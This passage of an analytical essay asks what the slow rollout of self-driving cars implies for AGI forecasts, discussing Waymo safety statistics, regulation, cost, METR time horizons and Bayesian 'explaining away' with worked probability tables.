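More cars shorten the test. Waymo's fleet of about 4,000 covers 275 million miles in roughly 16 months. Measuring something more common than death also shortens it. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or worse. Ruling out that rate takes only about 14 million miles without such a crash. Over its 271 million miles, Waymo had about three such crashes, while human drivers would have had about 58.

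This is strong evidence that the cars rarely injure people seriously, and it makes a high death rate unlikely. It doesn't rule out a fault that causes very few crashes but makes them unusually deadly.

Kalra and Paddock also recommended simulation and tests of particular scenarios. A company can stage a dangerous situation 1,000 times in a simulator instead of waiting for it to happen on the road. Waymo compares its cars' responses to such situations with those of a modeled driver who is sober and looking at the hazard. If the simulator is realistic, each test is much more informative than another mile of driving on a quiet road.

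### Did the need for proof delay anything?

Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 without waiting for this kind of proof. In 2024 its researchers published a comparison with human drivers that covered only 7.1 million miles, less than 3 per cent of the 275 million. To decide whether to release new software, Waymo uses a "safety case", a structured argument that draws on test results and engineering analysis. It then uses crash statistics to check whether the decision was sound.

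Kalra and Paddock had expected something like this. They concluded that test driving could not prove the cars safe before release, and they proposed pilot services with rules that regulators would revise as evidence arrived. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, added that a policy based only on safety at release can miss later gains, because cars may improve faster once they are in use.

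Preparing a safety case must have taken time, but much of that work is finding and fixing mistakes in the software. Only the time spent checking a program that was already good enough counts as a separate delay. There was probably some delay of this kind, but it seems unlikely to account for most of a decade.

The need for proof of safety may grow as fleets expand. David Harkey, president of the IIHS, warned that the current system for collecting crash data isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion, Infobae reported.

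Most other work needs much less testing to prove that a system is reliable. By the same formula, about 300 tasks without a mistake are enough to rule out an error rate of one in 100. Many copies of an AI could do 300 tasks in an afternoon if someone could grade the results. Work with rare disasters, such as running a power grid, is closer to driving. A general system might also need separate tests for thousands of different jobs, which could take a long time. But the tests only establish what the system can do, so they don't delay the date when it becomes able to do it.

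### Permission

In California, Waymo waited nearly nine months for the CPUC to approve its larger service area, a delay caused almost entirely by the need for permission. Better software would probably not have shortened the wait, since the DMV had already agreed to the change.

Local politics can also keep capable self-driving cars out of a city. Officials in some of the largest US cities are reluctant to let Waymo operate because they fear disrupted traffic and lost driving jobs, according to Infobae. Better self-driving would ease the fear about traffic, but it would give drivers more reason to worry about their jobs. California cities have little power to refuse robotaxis because local officials can't regulate them, which frustrates state senator Dave Cortese, according to Baron.

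Other restrictions are a response to bad driving. The DMV's freeway ban of November 2026 had much the same cause as Waymo's freeway pause in May. Waymo chose that pause itself and counted it among its "proactive decisions", according to Los Angeles Times' *Waymo suspends all freeway rides over safety* (2026). A forecaster who blames the ban on regulation, and then counts regulation as a separate obstacle, is counting weak software twice.

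The timing of Waymo's freeway rides also suggests that Californian regulators were not the main obstacle. Baron writes that Google's engineers had wanted to drive on freeways since the project began in 2009. Waymo started offering freeway rides in California and Arizona on the same day in November 2025, although it had carried the public around Phoenix in driverless cars since 2020. If California's rules had held it back, it could have started freeway rides in Arizona years earlier.

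The need for permission has therefore delayed driverless taxis in particular places, usually after the cars were good enough to operate elsewhere. It doesn't explain why no city had a large driverless service before 2020.

### Cost

Another reason Karpathy gave for the small number of driverless cars in 2025 was that they weren't economical. He admitted he knew nothing about the specifics of Waymo's system, but the size of its fleet is consistent with his view. In 2018 Waymo announced agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans. Its commercial fleet had only about 2,000 cars by August 2025, so a shortage of vehicles can't have kept it small. The fleet had doubled by September 2026.

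A company might keep its fleet small because each car loses money or because the software isn't ready for more places. Fleet size alone doesn't show which reason applies, and neither does the fare, since a company with patient investors can charge less than a ride costs. The cost of providing each ride is more informative.

Waymo's 4,000 cars provide more than 500,000 paid rides a week, or about 18 per car per day. If a car costs $100,000 and lasts five years (both invented figures), the vehicle adds about $3 to the cost of each ride, which seems affordable. But empty driving almost doubles the energy and wear that each paid mile has to cover, because nearly half of Waymo's miles in California have no rider aboard.

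Remote staff probably add little labour. If each of the 161,824 stops they handled in California in the third quarter of 2026 took two minutes, that would be about 5,400 hours of work. Human drivers averaging 15 miles an hour would have needed about 2.2 million hours to cover the same 33.3 million miles. On these assumptions, helping the cars takes about 0.25 per cent of the driving time it replaces, although staff also have to be paid while they wait.

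Some of the expense also comes from weak algorithms. Waymo pays for lidar, detailed maps and remote help partly because its software can't yet do without them. Losing permission can cost money too. The safety specialist Phil Koopman said that without freeways Waymo would struggle to serve airports, which he called "a huge fraction of the value they can unlock" (WFTV, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on US freeways*, 2026). In that case a single cause, bad driving in construction zones, led to a ban that reduced revenue, so it affected the software, the regulation and the business.

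Even with perfect software, the time needed to buy cars, build depots and install chargers would delay adoption. AI that works only on computers would avoid most of this delay because a company can copy a program in minutes, though it still has to pay for the chips and electricity that run each copy. AI that does physical work would need robots, and building and maintaining them could take as long as it has for cars.

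### Which definitions of AGI inherit these delays

An AGI timeline based on ability, like the one used here, is the least affected by these obstacles. Ability includes reliability, because a system that fails too often can't do the work, but a forecaster should already have allowed for that in her estimate for algorithms. The time it takes to prove a system safe, license it or build a fleet doesn't change the date.

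These obstacles matter more for definitions that mention cost. In 2023 Christiano defined transformative AI as systems with as much economic impact as low-cost simulations of any human expert. An expert-level system that was too expensive to run would not qualify. *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Willison, 2025) quotes Karpathy's practical standard that an AI agent should be "almost like an employee or an intern that you would hire". An employer would want some evidence of reliability and a reasonable price, but would not need a regulator's approval for most office jobs.

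If AGI is defined as AI doing most of the world's work, at or below the cost of human labour, every delay described here also delays AGI. Six years after Waymo opened to the public, its cars drive about one mile for every 15,000 that Americans drive. A forecaster who uses this definition should allow for slow approval and slow construction, and self-driving is reasonable evidence for both. She should use that evidence to estimate regulation and deployment, not to lower her estimate for algorithms.

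Wide deployment could also come before full ability. If rescuing stuck cars takes only 0.25 per cent of the labour that driving them did, a taxi company can replace nearly all its drivers with software that still can't drive without help. Other businesses might do the same, leaving the hardest cases to a few people. AGI would then seem to have arrived if it is defined by the share of work that AI does, but not if it is required to work alone.

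## Comparing driving with tasks where AI advanced faster

AI models now write most of the code that Anthropic merges, but no company offers a car that can drive wherever a person can. This is hard to reconcile with the argument from driving, which relies on the assumptions that AI masters easy tasks before hard ones and that driving must be easy because most adults learn it. If both were true, AI that can't drive everywhere should be a long way from doing an engineer's job.

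### The order researchers expected

Machine-learning researchers also once expected AI to master driving before writing or AI research. Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, surveyed 352 of them in May and June 2016. The combined answers gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform humans at driving a truck by 2027 and at writing a bestselling book by 2049. Depending on the region where the researchers had studied, their median estimate was ten to 13 years for automating a truck driver and 80 to 124 years for automating an AI researcher.

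It is too early to call the truck forecast wrong, and AI has not fully replaced either worker. But a gap of at least 65 years between replacing one and replacing the other now looks far too long.

The survey is weak evidence of what the field believed, because the answers depended heavily on how the questions were worded. Researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. For a logically similar question about every occupation, the figure was 122 years.

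### Moravec's paradox

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec argued that how hard a task is for people is a poor guide to how hard it is for machines. He wrote that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but not "the skills of a one-year-old when it comes to perception and mobility". This became known as Moravec's paradox.

He explained it by evolution. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Seeing a cyclist feels easier than doing algebra because human brains are much better at it. How hard a task feels to a person is therefore a poor guide to how much work a machine would have to do.

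Driving is mostly perception and quick reaction. Christiano wrote in 2023 that it could easily be as hard as being an engineer or a scientist, or harder. He denied that this was an after-the-fact excuse for self-driving cars being late, because the view that driving is easier had lost favor well before 2016. Brooks helped put forward Moravec's paradox in the 1980s, which holds that perception and movement are harder for machines than abstract reasoning. That is in some tension with his later claim that driving is a very low bound on human-level intelligence.

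The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan thinks the paradox is neither true nor useful. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (2026), he points out that nobody has tested it on a fair sample of tasks. Many tasks are easy for both people and machines, such as playing tic-tac-toe, and many are hard for both, such as predicting stock prices. AI researchers find those tasks uninteresting and mostly discuss the ones on which people and machines differ, so tasks that are easy for people seem to be hard for machines, and vice versa. The paradox also failed to predict progress in computer vision, which people cited as a hard problem until deep learning produced a breakthrough around 2012.

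Narayanan is probably right that the paradox can't predict which task AI will master next. But the argument from driving assumes that tasks that are easy for people are generally easy for machines, and his objection doesn't support that assumption. If a task's difficulty for people doesn't predict its difficulty for machines in either direction, the fact that teenagers can drive is no reason to expect AI to master driving first.

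He also doubts that a machine could learn to reason without the older abilities that support reasoning. If he is right, weak perception should hold back reasoning too. So far, AI models have improved quickly at programming while remaining poor at some visual tasks.

### Software and mathematics

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures their progress by time horizon. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mainly covers tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

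METR estimated in January 2026 that the horizon had risen from 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. By its estimates, the horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and about every 89 days since 2024. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that its tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours.

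The individual values are imprecise. The 95 per cent range for Claude Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, and METR corrected a mistake in its calculations in March 2026. But the uncertainty and the correction are both much smaller than the roughly ninetyfold rise.

METR (2026) also reports that horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software. In preliminary figures from 2025, performance on mathematics contests had improved about fiftyfold in one year.

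METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can grade. Most jobs involve other people, background knowledge and results that are harder to judge, and METR found that models do worse on messier tasks. A model with a horizon of 320 minutes therefore can't necessarily do every five-hour job. The software figures show rapid progress on a kind of work that suits AI.

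### Turning miles into a time horizon

In July 2025 METR compared time horizons on nine benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, video understanding and Tesla's driving. Horizons had doubled every two to six months in software and reasoning, but about every 20 months in Tesla's driving.

The driving figure comes from the FSD Community Tracker, a website where volunteers report how Tesla's driver-assistance software performs. They record each disengagement, when the driver has to take over. A disengagement counts as critical if safety was at stake, for example if the car was about to run a red light, and as non-critical if the car was only in the wrong lane or driving discourteously.

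To get a time horizon, METR converted the distance between disengagements into driving time and assumed that failures come at a constant rate. If T is the average time between failures, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

e^(−t/T)

This equals one half when

t = T × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 T

The horizon is shorter than the average because a few very long drives without a failure pull the average up.

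For example, *‘Elon is gambling’* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that version 13.2.9 of Tesla's driving software had a critical disengagement about every 340 miles in July 2025. At an assumed average of 30 miles an hour, that is 11.3 hours between failures and a horizon of about 7.9 hours, so the car would finish about half of all eight-hour drives without a dangerous mistake. By the same formula, it would have a 1 per cent chance of making one every 3.4 miles, which is far too often for a taxi.

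The result depends heavily on the choice of roads. In January 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 40 miles per critical intervention for city driving alone, up from 21. At 20 miles an hour, 40 miles gives a horizon of only 83 minutes.

Hours of driving and hours of programming also measure different things. METR says that solving 1,000 one-hour math problems is not a 1,000-hour task, because the problems are independent. A long drive splits up in much the same way, since the merge at mile 200 doesn't depend on the junction at mile three. A longer driving horizon therefore means the car makes fewer mistakes, while a longer software horizon means the model can complete more complicated work.

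This makes it nearly meaningless to ask which horizon is longer. The growth rates are easier to compare, although one measures how fast mistakes fall and the other how fast task difficulty rises. At one doubling every 20 months, Tesla would need about five and a half years to cut its mistakes by a factor of ten. Karpathy's recollection of his time at Tesla, which ended about when the tracker's data begin, implies that a tenfold cut took only 1.7 to 2.5 years.

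### How good is the driving data?

The tracker's volunteers decide where and when to use the system. If they switch it off before a difficult junction, the software looks safer than it is. If they use each new version on harder roads than the previous one, the figures understate its improvement. They also take over before anyone knows whether the car would have corrected itself, so a nervous driver records more failures than a relaxed one. Tesla has better data but doesn't publish it.

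Tesla is also a poor stand-in for the best self-driving technology. Waymo is probably far ahead, but it publishes no comparable series of data. By one estimate, its cars drove about 30,000 city miles between disengagements when it removed the safety drivers. Assuming an average speed of 20 miles an hour, METR's method would turn that into a horizon of more than 1,000 hours, hundreds of times longer than Tesla's 83 minutes. The comparison is rough because the companies may count disengagements differently. But if the gap is that large, a trend fitted to Tesla's data may mostly reflect Tesla's own progress rather than the field's.

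The 20-month figure is also out of date. The following distances come from Roth's *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, an informal analysis of the tracker's data up to mid-2026. The horizons are again based on a speed of 30 miles an hour.

| Tesla software version | Miles per critical disengagement | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 10.12.2 | 128 | 3.0 hours |
| 11.4.4 | 208 | 4.8 hours |
| 12.6.4 | 209 | 4.8 hours |
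| 13.2.9 | 395 | 9.1 hours |
| 14.2.2.5 | 1,051 | 24 hours |
| All of version 14, June 2026 | 1,950 | 45 hours |

The distance rose almost fivefold between version 13.2.9, which Tesla released in May 2025, and the June 2026 figure. It doubled about every six months, which is at the slow end of METR's range for software and reasoning. Roth fits a curve to all six points, giving the most weight to recent ones, and gets a doubling time of just under a year.

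Both estimates are uncertain. Version 14.1 appeared to drive 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, but that figure came from a handful of early drives and fell sharply when more people got the software. About three-quarters of the individual records for version 14 contain no critical disengagement, which makes the rate hard to measure. METR's result also changed from a preliminary version, which had Tesla improving sixfold in three years, or doubling about every 14 months. It seems safe to say that AI improved more slowly at driving than at software tasks until 2025, but it's unclear whether it still does.

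### What a slower rate can show

Until 2025, AI improved more slowly at driving than at software. A forecaster might take this gap as evidence that slow real-world experience is a separate bottleneck for physical tasks, since such a bottleneck should make driving improve more slowly.

The car's computer would also produce a gap between driving and tasks where AI advanced faster, because it changes only every few years. If larger models drive better, progress should come in steps as new computers are introduced, and should be slow on average.

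Differences in training also give a reason to expect faster progress in coding and mathematics than in driving. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests or a sum is correct, so a company can train a model on enormous numbers of graded attempts. Grading that many merges on to a busy motorway would be harder.

Because all three explanations make slow progress likely, the growth rates alone can't decide between them. Two other comparisons help a little.

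One comparison is with visual computer use, in which a model looks at a screen and works the mouse and keyboard. METR found that time horizons for these tasks were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software, which it attributes partly to poor perception. But it also found broadly similar exponential trends across the domains it studied. Weak perception therefore seems to have left computer use far behind software without making its progress especially slow. This is evidence against the idea that AI improves slowly at visual tasks in general. Slow real-world practice could still be the obstacle in driving, because developers can have a model practise on a screen as often as they like.

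The distance between critical disengagements in Tesla's self-driving software hardly changed from version 11.4.4 to 12.6.4, and 12.6 was the last version for cars with Hardware 3 computers. The distance then rose about ninefold in versions for newer computers. That timing fits the explanation that hardware was holding the software back, but much of the rise came between versions 13 and 14, without a new generation of computer, so better software must also have mattered. The sudden improvement fits less well with a fixed delay while cars gather experience, although Tesla's customers were also supplying data from more miles every year.

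### What remains of the lower bound

Brooks's argument that AGI can't arrive before machines can drive still holds for any definition of AGI that includes driving. But the comparison undermines a further claim that people often add, that AGI must come long after self-driving cars because most other work is harder. If driving is one of the harder tasks for a machine, AI might master many others first, and AGI could follow soon after a car that can drive anywhere.

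How much this matters depends on how much physical work the definition of AGI includes. Ho (2025) notes in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that, by some measures, remote work makes up only about 35 per cent of the tasks in the US economy. If AGI means a system that can do any job done at a computer, driving is excluded and the software trend is more relevant. If it means a system that can do nearly all valuable work, as it does here, the tasks that can't be done remotely are too large a share to leave out. Grace and colleagues used an even stricter definition, in which machines must beat people at every task, so the date depends on whichever task takes longest to achieve.

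Driving is among the best-documented examples of AI doing physical work, and it is reasonable to expect other physical jobs to lag behind software too. METR reports a more extreme case, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 having a time horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. But the lag for other jobs may differ in length from the lag for driving. A warehouse robot, for example, can move slowly, stop safely when it is unsure, and use a large computer in the same building.

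Software could mislead a forecaster in the opposite direction. Ho repeats Tamay Besiroglu's observation that the same kind of analysis, applied to chess, would have given the computers of the early 1990s time horizons of hours or days. Those computers could do almost nothing else. Programming is much broader than chess, so today's models are far more general, but fast progress in programming is still no better a guide to all human work than slow progress in driving.

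## Calculating the update without double counting

Possible causes of the delay in self-driving include weak algorithms, scarce data, small on-board computers and a further obstacle. A forecaster who considers them one at a time may blame each for the whole delay. Probability theory has a rule for dividing responsibility for one observation among several possible causes.

### Explaining away

In 1983 the computer scientists Kim and Pearl illustrated the rule with a story in *A Computational Model for Causal and Diagnostic Reasoning in Inference Systems*. A neighbour phones Mr Holmes to tell him that his burglar alarm is ringing. Holmes remembers that an earthquake set it off last time, and on the drive home he hears on the radio that there has just been an earthquake. Burglaries and earthquakes are unrelated, but the news makes a burglary less likely because the earthquake already explains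 the alarm.

Suppose a burglary and an earthquake each had a 20 per cent chance, either would certainly set off the alarm, and nothing else could. These numbers are invented, as are all the probabilities in the examples that follow unless the text names a source. The chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8, or 36 per cent. Once the alarm rings, the chance of a burglary rises to 0.20/0.36, or 56 per cent. After the radio report of an earthquake, it falls back to 20 per cent, because the alarm would have been ringing anyway. A burglar could still have broken in on the day of the earthquake, so the chance doesn't fall to zero.

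In *Explaining 'explaining away'*, Wellman and Henrion (1993) define the pattern as reasoning in which confirming one cause of an event reduces the need to invoke others. They argue that this reasoning also justifies Occam's razor, the principle that an explanation should have no more parts than it needs.

The causes may be connected before anyone observes the effect. In *Bayesian Networks* (Pearl and Russell, 2010), a wet pavement makes both rain and a running sprinkler more likely, and seeing that the sprinkler is on then makes rain less likely again. But the season affects both rain and sprinklers, so the two were never independent. Similarly, a self-driving company that runs out of money may be short of test miles, chips and researchers at the same time. The examples below simplify by treating the causes as independent.

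### When any one cause is enough

Suppose a forecaster gives a probability to each of four possible causes of the cars' failure: inadequate algorithms, too little data, too small a computer, and X, a separate obstacle that would have stopped the cars even without the other three. The forecaster assumes that any one of these would certainly have made the cars fail.

| Possible cause | Before | After the cars fail | After she also learns that the algorithms were too weak |
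|---|---|---|---|
| Weak algorithms | 0.50 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| Scarce data | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| Too little compute | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| X | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

The cars succeed only if all four causes are absent, which has a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 0.144. Failure therefore has a probability of 0.856. Since X always produces failure, her probability of X after seeing the cars fail is 0.20/0.856, or 0.23. Failure was likely even without X, so it raises her probability of X by only three percentage points. Once she knows that weak algorithms were enough to stop the cars, her probability of X returns to 0.20.

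Another forecaster also gives X a 20 per cent chance but thinks the cars had only a 10 per cent chance of failing without it. For her, the probability of X rises to 0.20/(0.20 + 0.80 × 0.10), or 0.71. This result requires her to have been very confident about everything else. If the three familiar causes were equally likely, each could have had only about a 3.5 per cent chance of being present. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 40 per cent chance that the algorithms for AGI would still be missing in 2043. Driving may need less than AGI does, but it would be odd to accept their estimate and also be nearly certain that the algorithms for driving were ready decades earlier.

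The list of causes can also be too long. Scarce data and weak algorithms are largely the same problem, so counting them as two independent causes makes the delay look better explained than it is and hides a little of the evidence for X. If the forecaster drops data from her list, the chance of failure without X falls from 0.82 to 0.70, and the probability of X rises to 0.26 instead of 0.23.

Explaining away also works in reverse. In *Qualitative propagation and scenario-based approaches to explanation of probabilistic reasoning*, Henrion and Druzdzel (2013) asked people to think aloud about Harry, who starts sneezing in a new acquaintance's house. He may have a cold, or a cat may have set off his allergy. Small paw-prints on the furniture suggest a cat, which makes a cold less likely. Then Harry hears a small dog barking next door. The dog could have left the prints, so the cat becomes less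 likely and the cold more likely again.

Likewise, evidence against one familiar explanation for the delay in self-driving cars makes the other explanations, including X, more likely. If the forecaster learned that the algorithms had been good enough, the probability of X would rise from 0.23 to 0.28. If she also ruled out data and compute, X would have to be the cause.

### When a cause makes failure only likely

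Weak algorithms might not have doomed the cars. Waymo partly made up for them with lidar, maps and remote staff, and a better-run company might have done so sooner. To allow for this, the forecaster can give each cause a strength, v, which is the chance that it produces failure when no other cause is present. If the causes act independently, the chance of failure is

1 − (1 − λ)(1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…

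with one v for each cause that is present. The remaining number, λ, is the "leak", the chance of failure from causes that she hasn't listed, such as a pandemic. Statisticians call this formula a noisy-OR.

Suppose each cause has a strength of 0.8, the algorithms are known to have been weak, and she leaves out data, compute and the leak. The probability of failure is then 0.80 without X and 1 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.96 with X. The likelihood ratio is 1.2, so the probability of X rises from 0.20 to 0.23. If data and compute each still have a 0.4 chance of having been inadequate, the ratio drops to 1.08 and the probability of X rises only to 0.21. Failure is therefore still slight evidence for X when a known cause wasn't certain to produce it, and each additional possible cause weakens that evidence.

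The strength of the remaining evidence depends mostly on how likely the known cause was to stop the cars by itself. If weak algorithms had only a 30 per cent chance of doing so, the ratio would be 0.86/0.30, or 2.9, and the probability of X would rise to 0.42. Anyone who uses the delay as evidence for a separate obstacle therefore has to argue that cars with such algorithms should have succeeded, as well as pointing out that they failed.

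People seem to find this kind of reasoning difficult. In *Explaining Away, Augmentation, and the Assumption of Independence*, Cruz, Hahn and colleagues (2020) analysed answers from 37 people about an invented fever spread by three species of mosquito. Participants were told that a woman had the fever and that an infected mosquito of one species had bitten her, then asked whether this made a bite from another species more likely, less likely or neither. The right answer was "less likely", but they chose it no more often than they would have by guessing.

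The correct change was only about four percentage points, so some participants may have thought it too small to matter. They did much better when one species had definitely not bitten her, which should have raised the probability of another by 16 points. Earlier studies had also found that people often explain away too little. A forecaster who goes by feel may therefore leave the probability of X too high after accepting another explanation.

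### Causes that need each other

Henrion and Druzdzel derived an exact condition for explaining away when two causes are independent before the effect is observed. It depends on two products. The first is the chance of the effect when both causes are present times its chance when neither is. The second is its chance with only one cause times its chance with only the other. Once the effect is observed, confirming one cause lowers the probability of the other if the first product is smaller than the second, and raises it if the first is larger.

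In their example of a rise, someone sees smoke and then finds a can of petrol. A fire needs both flammable material and something to ignite it, so that person should now think a spark is more likely.

One candidate for X may behave like the spark. Slow practice in the real world would hardly delay a program that learned to drive in ten hours, but it could badly delay one that needed millions of miles. The chance that the cars fail might look like this:

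| | Practice is fast | Practice is slow |
|---|---|---|
| Strong algorithms | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Weak algorithms | 0.3 | 0.9 |

In this example, slow practice and weak algorithms are independent possible causes, with starting probabilities of 0.20 and 0.50. The chance that the cars fail is 0.9 if both causes are present, 0.3 if only the algorithms are weak, and 0.1 if only practice is slow or neither cause is present. The cars' failure raises the probability of slow practice from 0.20 to 0.38. Learning that the algorithms were weak raises it further, to 0.43, because the product of the failure chances for both causes and neither (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) is greater than the product for each cause alone (0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03).

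An obstacle that matters only while algorithms are weak is not a separate bottleneck, so this doesn't show that the delay is evidence of two obstacles. A forecaster who has already allowed for the time it takes to find better algorithms shouldn't subtract anything more for that obstacle.

Even the direction of the update can depend on a cause that nobody is discussing. *Intercausal Reasoning with Uninstantiated Ancestor Nodes* (Druzdzel and Henrion, 2013) gives an example with three possible causes of an observed effect. If the third cause is known to be present, or known to be absent, confirming one of the other two makes the other less likely. If the third has a 50 per cent chance of being present, confirming one makes the other more likely. This happens because, averaged over the third cause, the probability of the effect is 0.99 with both of the other causes, 0.50 with either alone and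 0.30 with neither, and 0.99 × 0.30 is more than 0.50 × 0.50.

They proved that this reversal can't happen in a noisy-OR. A forecaster who is unsure about several causes can therefore rely on explaining away if the causes are alternatives, but she has to write out the whole table if some of them work together.

### Shortfalls that add up

Shortfalls in algorithms and compute are usually matters of degree, and they add up when measured in orders of magnitude. If a car's software is ten times less efficient than it should be and its computer is ten times too small, each shortfall is one order of magnitude, and together they leave the car two orders of magnitude, or a hundred times, short.

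Suppose the forecaster expects exactly that. Each shortfall has a mean of 1 and a variance of 1, follows a bell curve and is independent of the other. She then learns that the total is 3, so the cars were a thousand times short. Her surprise is the observed total minus the expected total, which is 1. The rule for sharing it is

new estimate = old estimate + (its variance ÷ total variance) × surprise

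Each shortfall accounts for half of the total variance, so she assigns it half of the surprise. Both estimates rise to 1.5 and add up to the observed 3. If she adds the whole surprise to each, both become 2 and the total becomes 4, which is ten times the shortfall she observed.

The quantity she was less sure about gets the larger share of the surprise. If the variance were 4 for compute and 1 for algorithms, her estimate for compute would rise to 1.8 and her estimate for algorithms only to 1.2. If she added a separate obstacle with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.25 to the original pair, she would attribute a ninth of the surprise to it, or a factor of about 1.3 out of the thousand.

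Measuring one part directly also determines the other. If an engineer found that the computers had been a hundred times too small, compute would account for 2 of the 3 orders of magnitude. That would leave 1 for algorithms, which was her original estimate, so she would have no reason to think worse of the algorithms than she did before.

Because shortfalls add up, a good result in one area can make up for a bad result in another. Christiano made this point in 2023 when he criticised forecasts that multiply the probabilities of many requirements. If five independent quantities each have a 50 per cent chance of beating their average, the chance that all five do is only 3 per cent. But if the outcome depends on their sum, and each follows a bell curve, the chance that the sum beats its average is still 50 per cent. He later conceded that the criticism was partly unfair to Allyn-Feuer and Sanders,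 since their estimate of computing costs did allow for algorithms much more efficient than the brain.

### Factors in a chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's forecast multiplies ten probabilities, each conditional on success at the earlier steps. A two-factor example shows where the double counting happens. A forecaster gives a 0.75 chance that someone finds the algorithms for AGI by her deadline, and a 0.60 chance that the next step succeeds if they do. Her probability that both happen is 0.45.

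She decides that the delay in self-driving cars should lower the algorithm factor to 0.60. If missing algorithms fully explain the delay, the next factor stays at 0.60 and the product falls to 0.36. If she also lowers the next factor to 0.40 because driving was hard, the product falls to 0.24, a third less than it should be.

Out of 1,000 possible futures, the algorithms arrive in time in 750 and don't in the other 250. The next step succeeds in 450 of the 750 and fails in 300. Suppose the cars are late in 40 per cent of the futures where the algorithms arrive in time and in 80 per cent of those where they don't.

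| | All futures | Futures with late cars |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms arrive, next step succeeds | 450 | 180 |
| Algorithms arrive, next step fails | 300 | 120 |
| Algorithms don't arrive | 250 | 200 |
| Total | 1,000 | 500 |

Among the 500 futures with late cars, the algorithms arrive in 300, or 60 per cent. The next step succeeds in 180 of those 300, which is still 60 per cent. Excluding the futures without late cars removed the same proportion from each of the top two rows, so the ratio between them didn't change.

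She could still believe that whatever threatens the next step also delayed the cars. If so, she should change the table before she changes the factor. If the cars are late in 60 per cent of the futures where only the next step fails, 180 of those futures remain instead of 120. The algorithm factor becomes 0.64, the next factor 0.50 and their product 0.32. The next factor has fallen, but the algorithm factor has fallen less than before, because the delay now counts as evidence against both.

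The lower figure of 0.24 is possible, but self-driving cars would have to be three times as likely to arrive late when the algorithms don't arrive as when both steps succeed, and more than twice as likely when only the next step fails. A forecaster who can defend both ratios may use it. Small cuts made without such a defence can still have a large effect, since lowering each of ten factors by a tenth because driving was hard reduces their product by 65 per cent.

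### When the cars work

Self-driving cars that work should also change a forecast. Suppose the forecaster gives equal probability to the low and high estimates of the brain's computing power, which imply that driving takes about 1e14 and 1e19 FLOP/s respectively. If the low estimate is right, she thinks there was a 50 per cent chance that cars would drive well on about 1e14 FLOP/s by now, since they would still need good software. If the high estimate is right, she thinks the chance was only 5 per cent. A car that drives well on about 1e14 FLOP/s therefore favours the low estimate by 10 to 1 and raises its probability from 0.50 to 0.91.

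She can allow for maps, remote staff and heavy training by raising the 5 per cent figure. If those aids gave a small computer a 25 per cent chance even on the high estimate, the ratio would be 2 and the probability of the low estimate would rise only to 0.67. The calculation also assumes that the cars run on about 1e14.

The result changes the compute factor in her AGI forecast. If that factor is 0.6 under the low estimate and 0.1 under the high one, its weighted average is 0.35 before updating, 0.55 after the stronger update and 0.43 after the weaker one.

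She originally gave failure a 50 per cent chance under the low estimate and a 95 per cent chance under the high one, so if the cars had failed, her probability for the low estimate should have fallen from 0.50 to 0.34. Her updated probabilities after success and failure, weighted by the 27.5 and 72.5 per cent chances of those results, average 0.50. This average always equals the starting probability. So if she planned to lower her probability when the cars failed, she has to raise it when they work, and for a given planned reduction, the less likely she thought success was, the more she has to raise it.

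Updating on a success is also easier than updating on a failure. Cruz and colleagues explain that the causes in a noisy-OR remain independent when the effect, here failure, is definitely absent. In the four-cause example with strengths of 0.8, each cause, if present, had a 20 per cent chance of letting the cars succeed, so a success divides the odds of each cause by five. The probability of weak algorithms falls from 0.50 to 0.17, the probabilities of scarce data and too little compute each fall from 0.40 to 0.12, and the probability of X falls from 0.20 to 0.05. The forecaster can apply the whole update to every cause, because each one had to be either absent or overcome.

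That holds only for the kind of driving that succeeded, and only from the date it succeeded. Driverless taxis on city streets in 2026 are not evidence against weak algorithms having held them back in 2018. They are also not evidence against X as an explanation for what the cars still can't do, such as driving wherever a person can.

### Delays that the known causes don't predict

The delay in self-driving should make a forecaster think a separate obstacle to AGI is more likely if the delay is longer than the known causes would produce. To test this, the forecaster has to write down how long a delay to expect from those causes alone.

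Suppose she starts counting in April 2016, the date of Christiano's forecast about driverless taxis in ten US cities by July 2023. If only the known causes are present, she expects the taxis to take eight years to reach ten cities, with a standard deviation of three years. If X is also present, she expects 14 years, with the same standard deviation. She gives X a 20 per cent chance, so her overall probability of ten cities by July 2023 is 32 per cent, within the 30 to 40 per cent that Christiano later thought he should have given. The likelihood ratio is the probability density at the actual delay if X is present, divided by the density at that delay if X is absent.

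| Years to reach ten cities | Likelihood ratio for X | Probability of X |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.14 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 11 | 1.0 | 0.20 |
| 13 | 3.8 | 0.49 |
| 15 | 14 | 0.78 |

Waymo took between 9.9 and 10.5 years, depending on which cities and services count. With these numbers, the delay lowers the probability of X to between 0.11 and 0.15, even though nearly every company had promised a much shorter timeline.

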